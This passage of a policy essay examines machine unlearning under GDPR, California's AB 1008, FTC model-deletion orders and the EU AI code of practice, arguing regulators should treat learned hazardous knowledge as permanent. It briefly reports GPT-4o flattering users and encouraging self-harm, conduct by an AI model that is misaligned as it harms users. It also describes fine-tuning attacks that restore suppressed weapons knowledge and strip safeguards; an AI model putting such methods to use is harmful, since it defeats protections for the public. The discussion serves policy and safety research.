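In September 2024, Ireland's regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, whether AI models trained on personal data count as anonymous. In the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the regulators concluded that each model needs its own assessment, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it. A model fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their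 voice, for example, can never count as anonymous.

For other models, the developer has to show that there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it by questioning the model, on purpose or by accident. This must hold for every person in the data, so a low average rate of leakage is not enough if a few people's details come out easily.

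Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. That includes people who were never meant to have access to the model. What is reasonably likely depends on the cost and time involved, the available technology, and who can access the model, so a public model may need to withstand tougher tests than one that only employees can use.

The two conditions roughly match the distinction between removal and suppression. The EDPB notes that measures affecting a model's outputs may make personal data harder to obtain through questions without reducing the risk that someone extracts it directly. A filter could therefore help a developer meet the second condition but not the first. Most unlearning methods might do little better for an open-weight model. If a few fine-tuning steps restored addresses as easily as they restored answers about biology, regulators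 could hardly consider fine-tuning an unlikely means of recovering personal data.

The opinion's examples of attacks include trying to make a model reproduce its training text and trying to determine whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). The list doesn't include fine-tuning, but it isn't meant to be complete. The board also warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test.

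Anonymity is a different standard from erasure. A company could satisfy the woman's Article 17 request by fully removing her record, but the model would still not be anonymous if it could reproduce her neighbour's. To make the model anonymous, the company would have to address the personal data of everyone in the training data, including people who never requested erasure.

The board also counts false details about a person as personal data when a model has inferred them statistically. This is a problem for unlearning methods such as AltPO, which reward plausible wrong answers. A wrong birthplace for an invented novelist harms nobody, but a wrong address for a real woman may send her former partner to a stranger's home.

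The board mentions unlearning only as an optional safeguard. A company that relies on legitimate interest has to weigh that interest against people's rights, and it can add safeguards to strengthen its case. The board suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data and explain how to reproduce this, so that the company can assess whether unlearning would help. It also suggests using techniques after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data". Neither suggestion is a finding that unlearning satisfies Article 17.

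The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, had covered machine unlearning in a report the month before. In the law review article *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad cite that report and compare unlearning methods with the legal duties. They conclude that approximate methods and output suppression often lack the precision to fully satisfy the right to erasure.

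Companies have this duty even when it is hard to fulfil. A task force that the board set up on ChatGPT had already stated that technical impossibility does not excuse a breach of the GDPR. Feasibility does matter later, when a regulator chooses what to order.

### Orders to delete a whole model

If a developer had no lawful basis for using personal data in training, European regulators can fine it, restrict its use of the data or make it erase the affected part of the dataset. If erasing that part is impossible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, if this is proportionate. They can weigh the seriousness of the breach, the risk to the people concerned, the cost, and what the developer could do to put things right, such as retraining.

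A developer can keep using a model that was developed unlawfully in one way, which is to make it anonymous and be able to demonstrate this. The GDPR then no longer applies to running the model, and the earlier breach should not affect its later use. Reliable removal would therefore be very valuable to a developer in this position. Suppression probably would not be enough, because the first of the board's two conditions concerns what someone could extract directly from the model.

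A company that uses another developer's model has duties too. It should check, for example, whether the training data came from a data breach or whether a court has found that the developer used the data unlawfully. The developer may also have to tell the companies using its model about an erasure. With an open-weight model, it may not know who most of them are, and it can't make them replace their copies.

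The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further and ordered companies to destroy models. Its first such order, in 2019, required the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete any algorithms or equations that came even partly from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users (Mintz, 2024). The FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, had similar terms. According to Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, Everalbum had to delete the facial recognition technology it had improved with improperly obtained photos. They quote a statement that describes this requirement as a welcome correction, because commissioners had previously voted to let offenders keep technology that owed much of its value to such data.

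Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. CyberScoop counted five cases up to the FTC's proposed settlements with Amazon. One of those settlements required Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, to delete algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* reports that other regulators and private litigants are taking up the remedy, and that its use is spreading beyond cases of unlawfully collected data.

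Destroying a model avoids the main difficulty with unlearning, which is proving that the remaining weights contain no trace of the data. But these cases involved specialised products such as facial recognition, and destroying a large language model under the same kind of order would cost far more.

### California's AB 1008

An early version of California's Assembly Bill 1008 would have stated that personal information can exist in "the model weights of artificial neural networks", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The legislature had removed that wording by 3 July 2024. The version described by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) refers instead to "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". The governor signed the bill that September, and it amended the definition of personal information in the California Consumer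 Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law.

The change moves attention from what a model contains to what a system can output. According to Francis and colleagues, a legislative analysis from the end of August listed four ways a company could answer a deletion request:

1. Filter what goes into and comes out of the system.
2. Leave the person's information out of the training data.
3. Fine-tune the model so that the system doesn't output the information.
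4. Change the model's weights directly for the same purpose.

The first leaves the weights unchanged, and the second helps only with models the company hasn't trained yet. The third and fourth cover most of what researchers call unlearning, although the analysis doesn't use that word in this list. Neither requires the company to show that the information has left the weights. On this reading, suppression is enough for California, but a European regulator applying the anonymity test would also ask whether the information could be extracted directly.

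However, the analysis isn't part of the statute, and the statute doesn't define a "system". A chatbot with a good filter may be unable to output the woman's address even though the model behind it can. If the company publishes that model without the filter, the same weights could be part of a system that does output the address. The state's attorney general and its privacy agency will have to decide how the law applies to such cases. The law also exempts publicly available information, which makes up much of the text that developers collect from the web.

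### The EU code of practice

The most detailed European guidance on dangerous knowledge is a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists more than twenty signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have all released important open-weight models, are not on the list.

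The safety chapter applies to the few developers whose models pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names biological, chemical and cyber threats among the risks that every such developer must assess. Signatories promise safeguards robust enough "under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. An unlearning method that ten biology texts can undo might be acceptable behind a company's own service, but it would be hard to call robust in an open-weight model.

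The chapter lists eight examples of safeguards. One is filtering and cleaning training data, for example to remove data that could teach a model bad habits, such as misleading accounts of its own reasoning. Removing weapons knowledge would also fit the general description, though Samwald and colleagues chose a different example. Other safeguards on the list include filtering prompts and replies, training a model to refuse, and holding back the weights at first. The chapter never mentions unlearning, but a developer could still use it, since the list ends with "other emerging safety mitigations" and signatories may choose methods that aren't on it.

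One passage in the introduction encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities, which closely matches the aim of precise unlearning. It acknowledges that such precision takes more work than blunter methods. The chapter doesn't say which method would achieve this.

The testing requirements are stricter than those in most of the unlearning literature. Testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, which can mean fine-tuning the model, and they need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. Developers must also estimate how likely their safeguards are to become less effective. Comparing scores on plain WMDP questions before and after unlearning would fall far short of these requirements.

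### What protects current models

In its description of GRAM, Anthropic briefly explains that companies currently limit access to dual-use abilities through refusal training and filters on prompts and replies. It doesn't list unlearning among these safeguards. It says they are hard to make robust without also making the model worse at answering harmless requests.

Restricting who can use a model is another common measure, as in OpenAI's plan for Astra's strongest cyber abilities.

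These measures depend on the developer keeping control of the weights, so open-weight releases need other safeguards. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss. It had removed some material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from their training data, reusing filters from the earlier GPT-4o. This shows that a leading developer was willing to change what a commercial-scale model learned, although filtering training data isn't unlearning.

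OpenAI's researchers also attacked the larger model themselves before its release, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems. The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what was already available.

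This was a much more demanding test than most unlearning methods have faced, because the attackers had a leading company's training tools and expertise. But it measured how dangerous the model could become, not how much the filter reduced that danger. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have needed to train an otherwise identical model without it, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their smaller models. A model could also stay below the threshold because it wasn't very capable in the first place. And the browser could have supplied facts that the filter had kept out, which makes the test realistic but makes the filter's effect even harder to judge.

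The results also don't establish how dangerous the model will be in future. The comparison with o3 was useful for deciding whether to release the model at the time, but anyone can still download the 2025 weights and fine-tune them with newer methods or better data.

### What developers leave out

Anthropic's short account of current safeguards across the industry doesn't mention unlearning. This is some evidence that companies don't rely on unlearning, but not strong evidence, because the account also omits data filtering, which OpenAI had already used for gpt-oss.

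Companies also have reasons to keep some safeguards secret. If a developer announced that it had unlearned a particular family of viruses, it would be telling attackers what to try to recover. The EU code allows for this secrecy. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a report on their safeguards and the limitations, but the public gets at most a summary, from which the company can remove details that would weaken its protections or reveal commercial secrets. The AI Office may therefore know of uses of unlearning that are not public.

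A developer might also use unlearning as one of several safeguards without relying on it. Even partial suppression could slow an attacker, and a company might not think its use of unlearning worth announcing. Still, the published tests give developers good reason not to depend on unlearning for their most dangerous subjects.

### Answering a deletion request

For personal data, too, companies can act on the outputs instead of the weights. Francis and colleagues cite a ChatGPT feature that lets people ask OpenAI to remove their personal data from the model's outputs, and they describe this as suppression.

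A filter has to recognise what it blocks, so the company must keep some record of the woman's address for as long as the filter runs. If the law treats the model as containing her data, her details may end up in two places, the weights and the filter.

The filter also has to cover the different ways people might ask. A filter that looks for the woman's name may miss a question about who lives above a certain bakery, and blocking every answer that contains her name will also block answers about other people who share it. Catching the obvious questions still helps her, as long as the company runs the model and her former partner isn't determined.

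Leaving her record out of the next model's training data is more thorough, and she may only have to wait until the company trains that model. But the old version may remain in use, and an open-weight version will remain available indefinitely. Hutson and colleagues also cite research on how differences between the original model and the unlearned one can leak information about the deleted data. Someone with both versions could compare them, so a deletion request from a person in hiding could draw attention to the record she wanted removed.

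## Policy that assumes reliable removal does not exist

Suppose a regulator lets a company train a model on hazardous biology papers because the company promises to make the model unlearn them before release. If the unlearning only suppresses the knowledge and the weights are already public, nobody can undo the mistake. A regulator who assumed the model would retain the knowledge would have been stricter about allowing the papers in training or about the release. Regulators therefore have reason to treat what a model has learned as permanent until a removal method passes strong tests.

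Assuming that reliable removal does not exist is a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. Policymakers can adopt it without believing that removal is impossible, and the results for UNDO and CIR suggest that it may be possible. The assumption is the safer one because a developer who wrongly withholds a model's weights can publish them later, but can't take them back once they are published. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls this asymmetry one of the defining features of managing open-weight models. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, publishes the open-weight GLM models, so the restrictions would apply to its own releases.

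Several groups have proposed parts of such a policy, though not all of them would accept the whole.

### Deciding on dangerous data before training

Tse and colleagues want developers to decide, before training starts, what goes into the training data and how large the model will be. They cite evidence that larger models have a wider "safety gap," their term for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model after someone removes them. A developer who chooses a larger model therefore relies more heavily on its safeguards.

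Decisions about training data are hard to postpone. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that a filter didn't work, and may then have to start again. They also find that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. This is a problem for policy, because a narrow filter would remove the smallest amount of useful knowledge. They count OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss among the failures, although there is no unfiltered version of that model to compare it with.

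Bogen and colleagues think developers may be able to exclude some data outright, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. But most hazardous knowledge comes from documents that also have legitimate uses, so excluding them means losing some ordinary science. Under the permanence assumption, developers have to decide before training how much of it to give up, because they can't rely on removing the hazardous knowledge later.

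### Assessing a model as if its unlearning had failed

Tse and colleagues would measure the danger of an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could extract from it through fine-tuning. They describe four levels of attacker, from ordinary users with published jailbreaks to groups with resources comparable to the developer's. The levels aren't separate in practice, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and upload the result for people with no technical skill. A developer who plans only for ordinary users with published jailbreaks will therefore underestimate what those users can do.

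This suggests using a model's score before unlearning as a first estimate for the unlearned model, because a little fine-tuning often restores that score. The developer should then fine-tune the model for the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because the result could be more dangerous than the original. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models under malicious fine-tuning.

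A company that keeps its weights private can reasonably be somewhat less pessimistic, but the weights could still be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025, but it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

### Treating publication as final

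In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have withdrawn those copies. A hosting platform can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to casual misuse, but anyone with a copy can keep it or share it elsewhere.

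Proposals therefore focus on what happens before publication. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model's weights with basic precautions. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, perhaps through a hosted service or to vetted researchers. The developer suspends the release of a red model.

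They give Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then more people got access through a hosted service, and the company published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Stages like these protect people only if the developer is willing to stop at one of them.

Tse and colleagues also say that the remaining risk of an open-weight model depends largely on whether its safety training would survive further training. So unlearning alone shouldn't move a model from yellow to green unless someone has shown that the unlearning survives further training.

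### Counting unlearning as only one layer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives unlearning a limited role. It says that using unlearning to target harmful capabilities can make models substantially safer, but with the loss of some beneficial uses. It warns that current algorithms can be "non-robust" and have unintended effects on other abilities, and that attempts to use unlearning to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning have so far had limited success. The interim report of May 2024, which Bogen and colleagues quote, was more positive, saying that unlearning could "help to remove certain undesirable capabilities".

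The usual answer to weak safeguards is to combine several. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one component of a broader safety framework, and Bogen and colleagues place it alongside measures such as licences and acceptable-use policies. But the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past even combined safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

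How much a second layer of protection helps depends on whether the same attack defeats both layers. Suppose refusal training and unlearning each fail against 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, only 1% get past both. If a single round of fine-tuning undoes both, 10% still get past, and the second layer adds nothing. Łucki et al. largely reversed both refusal training and unlearning by fine-tuning on ten biology texts, so a regulator shouldn't count the two as separate protections for published weights. An attack that defeats unlearning is less likely to also defeat filters and account bans, but these work only while the company runs the model.

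### Requiring outsiders to test claims of removal

Barez and colleagues consider the usual scores unsuitable when safety depends on unlearning. They want tests of whether anyone can recover the knowledge, whether it returns during long interactions, and whether it remains inaccessible in unfamiliar contexts and under deliberate attack. They also want to test whether the model can rebuild the ability from what it kept, which goes further than a retraining test.

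Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights and internal states. They also say developers should repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or form of release. A certificate of removal would then apply to only one version of one model, and a developer who later gave that model web access would need to repeat the relevant tests.

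Outside testing matters because it has already exposed weaknesses in removal methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, red-teaming by second parties found that the best tamper-resistant unlearning withstood only several hundred steps of adversarial fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood about 10,000 steps. Under this policy, a developer could still use a method that fails such a test, but couldn't cite that method as a reason to publish.

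### Deleting the whole model as a last resort

Bogen and colleagues think it would probably be an extreme reading of European law to require erasing an entire model because one person asks for deletion. The model also contains what it learned from everyone else's data. They understand why unlearning appeals to regulators as a more precise alternative to the deletion orders some have already issued.

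If regulators can't rely on removing dangerous knowledge from a model, they still have choices short of destroying it. They can restrict who uses the model, or order the company to retrain it without the data. Deletion makes sense when the company can't restrict access, retrain the model, or keep the weights secure. A deletion order would need to cover backups and any models distilled from the original. It would also have to come before the weights are published, because afterwards the company can delete only its own copies.

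### What counts as a reasonable effort

All of this would be excessive for most requests to remove something from a model. Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. The authorities might expect a company to remove specified training data and suppress related outputs. If the company did so and the model still occasionally produced something similar, they would look at how the company had handled the problem instead of seeking massive fines. What counts as reasonable would depend on the law, and Bogen and colleagues want researchers to test methods against a particular law's requirements instead of claiming general compliance.

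They also warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". The computer scientist Ed Felten called the same hope for computers a fallacy, because a machine that can run any useful program can also run harmful ones.

A best-efforts standard is sensible for deciding whether to punish a company after something has gone wrong, but not for deciding whether to allow a release that could contribute to mass deaths, because the company's diligence would do nothing for the victims. Regulators could apply best efforts to ordinary copyright and privacy complaints, and the permanence assumption to releases that could cause catastrophic harm. A hidden home address is harder to classify because the harm may be irreversible, but retraining a model for every such address would be a heavy burden.

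Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) are more optimistic in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*. They want lawmakers to explicitly endorse unlearning as a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and identify six possible uses for it: improving accuracy, reducing bias, protecting confidential training data, undoing data poisoning (the insertion of harmful examples by an attacker), limiting other dangerous outputs, and helping with copyright.

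Their case is strongest when the goal is accuracy. If a medical system learned from mislabelled scans, it only has to diagnose patients accurately after unlearning. Nobody needs to prove that the scans left no trace in its weights.

Marino and colleagues acknowledge larger gaps in the other uses. Unlearning can't fix bias that comes from missing data, and current methods mostly fail against poisoning. For confidential data, they prefer differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can influence a model during training. For copyright, they assume unlearning wouldn't cure a violation that already happened in training, though it might prevent further copying in outputs. For weapons knowledge, they say formal guarantees are hard, if not impossible, to specify because the forget set is difficult to define. Lawmakers could therefore endorse unlearning for accuracy without accepting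 it as a reason to publish a model that has learned about weapons.

### What the assumption could cost

The permanence assumption is too pessimistic about current methods. CIR, for example, resists retraining much better than RMU does. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. Many people who might misuse a model have neither. If suppression means that recovering the knowledge takes a month instead of an afternoon, some of them will give up. A policy that gives the developer no credit for suppression ignores this benefit.

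Only one attacker has to restore the suppressed knowledge, because others can then copy the altered model. If an attack costs $50,000 and the attacker shares the result with 1,000 people, the cost is $50 per person. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their general safeguards. Suppression is therefore most useful against isolated attackers, or when hosting platforms quickly remove altered copies. It is worth adding to a model that a developer has other good reasons to publish, but it does little to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be too dangerous.

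A more serious objection is that strict rules would block useful models. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of a language that large developers neglect can adapt one, and people defending computer networks can study one without depending on a few suppliers. Safety research would also suffer, because Łucki et al., Deeb and Roger, and most of the others who exposed the weaknesses of unlearning relied on access to the weights of models such as Llama and Zephyr.

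The rules would also favour large companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. A company that trains several models a year could perhaps make a correction in the next one. For a small developer, an order to retrain could mean abandoning the project, and outside audits would add to its costs. This could leave fewer independent developers and give more power to the companies that already dominate the field.

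One reply is to limit the rules to models that need them. Tse and colleagues apply their framework only to open-weight models near the frontier in dangerous subjects, and propose lighter measures for weaker ones. They also compare each release with what people can already get elsewhere. If a new model adds almost no danger, there is little reason to hold it back.

A weakness of that comparison is that small increases add up. If each of 20 releases raises the risk by 2% over the level left by the previous one, the total rises by about 49%. Tse and colleagues therefore want periodic reviews of the cumulative trend. Even with those reviews, a regulator would struggle to justify refusing the twentieth developer a 2% increase after allowing the same increase to the first nineteen.

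Supporters of open models also have a reason to want strict tests. CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* warns that a single serious misuse could turn the public against openness altogether. It describes unlearning as a promising safeguard and calls for standards that set clear thresholds for open release.

The policy would not be out of date even if filtering is already good enough in some fields, as it may be. The policy assumes that knowledge a model has learned can't be reliably removed, and a filtered model may never have learned it. How far to trust a filter is less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a tenfold advantage for filtering over later defences, but that figure comes from O'Brien and colleagues' fairly small models, and web search can supply what a filter kept out. A filtered model should therefore face the same outside tests as an unlearned one.

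Finally, a fixed assumption can become outdated. A regulator could still be citing RMU's failures years after someone had found a method that works. CIR is already a clear advance on RMU, although Bogen and colleagues thought technical solutions were unlikely to improve significantly soon. Developers would also have less reason to pay for the research if no result could change the rules.

### Rules that lapse when the evidence arrives

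Companies' safety frameworks already contain conditional promises. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that will tighten security if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons. A regulator could likewise promise to relax a restriction if a removal method passes a stated test. Tse and colleagues come close to this when they suggest that thresholds for open models might rise as the community develops better defences, but they don't say what evidence about unlearning would be enough to justify raising them.

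The test would have to compare the unlearned model with one that was never taught the subject, since any model can learn a subject afresh. Besides the varied outside attacks that newer methods such as CIR have yet to face, a regulator might require the following:

1. The outside teams fine-tune for at least the 10,000 steps used against filtered models, and even their most successful attack leaves the unlearned model no better than the never-taught one.
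2. The result holds in models close to the size that the rule covers.
3. It still holds after a year in which anyone may attack a public model that has unlearned a harmless substitute, such as a branch of medicine.

The number of questions matters more than it might seem. Suppose both models score 30% on $n$ questions. Treating their answers as independent, the largest true advantage that a one-sided 95% bound leaves open is about

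$$1.645\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{n}}.$$

That is about 20 percentage points with the roughly 29 biology questions in Xiao and colleagues' test. To reduce it to 5 points, the testers would need about 450 questions, or somewhat fewer if the two models tend to miss the same questions.

A pass should relax the rule only for that method, subject and range of model sizes. If someone later finds a working attack, the regulator can restore the restriction for new models but can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. It would therefore make sense to accept weaker evidence for a hosted model than for published weights.

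The most expensive requirement is the never-taught model. For a leading model, it could mean a second training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and if nobody could afford the test, the restriction would be permanent in practice. If the trend with size was clear, a regulator could instead accept results from a series of smaller models, like the seven sizes at which Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering. This would be cheaper but less certain, since the trend might not continue in larger models.

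### A dangerous protocol found after training

Suppose a developer has trained a model and plans to publish its weights. In the final tests, the model accurately describes a dangerous laboratory protocol. The developer had tried to filter such material from the training data, but some got through.

Under a rule that accepts ordinary unlearning scores, the developer writes a forget set and applies a method like RMU. The model's score on private questions about the protocol falls to chance, and its general knowledge score drops by a point. The developer publishes the weights. Months later, a university fine-tunes the model on general biology texts to make a teaching assistant, which unintentionally brings the protocol back. The developer can release a corrected version, but the old copies remain. Society has to rely on outside defences, such as DNA manufacturers checking their orders for dangerous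 sequences.

Under the permanence assumption, the developer treats the model as still knowing the protocol. Outside experts fine-tune it and find out how much it would add to published papers and existing open models. If it adds very little, the developer can publish. If it adds a lot, the developer can compare publication with a hosted service. Let $B$ be the benefit of publishing the weights, $b$ the benefit of offering the model only through a service, $q$ the chance that someone can recover the protocol from the published weights, and $H$ the expected harm if they can. Ignoring the smaller risk from the hosted model, publication is better only if

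$$B - b > qH.$$

Suppose $B$ is 100, $b$ is 70 and $H$ is 1,000, all in the same units. Publishing is worthwhile only if $q$ is below 3%. Under the permanence assumption, $q$ is 1 until a method has passed the tests, so the developer keeps the weights private. It can still apply unlearning to the hosted model as an extra safeguard. If $H$ were only 20, the developer could publish even with $q$ at 1, so the assumption doesn't rule out every release. Real values for $H$ would be very uncertain, and much of the disagreement over open weights is about how large $H$ is.

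The developer could also retrain the model and publish the new version. If it had recorded the order of its training data and saved copies of the weights during training, it could restart from the last copy made before the protocol first appeared in the data. Otherwise it would have to start from the beginning. Filtering seems to work poorly on niche topics, so a filter for this one protocol might fail again. The developer would therefore probably have to remove more of the surrounding biology and then repeat the outside tests.

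If retraining costs a large company 20 units and the new model is as useful as the old one, publishing it is worth 80, which is more than the hosted service is worth. The same work might cost a small developer the equivalent of 60, leaving 40, so the developer would do better to keep the weights private, which is the unfairness critics worry about. A removal method that had passed the tests would help the small developer most. If there were evidence that $q$ was 1%, the expected harm would fall to 10, and both companies could unlearn the protocol and publish without retraining.
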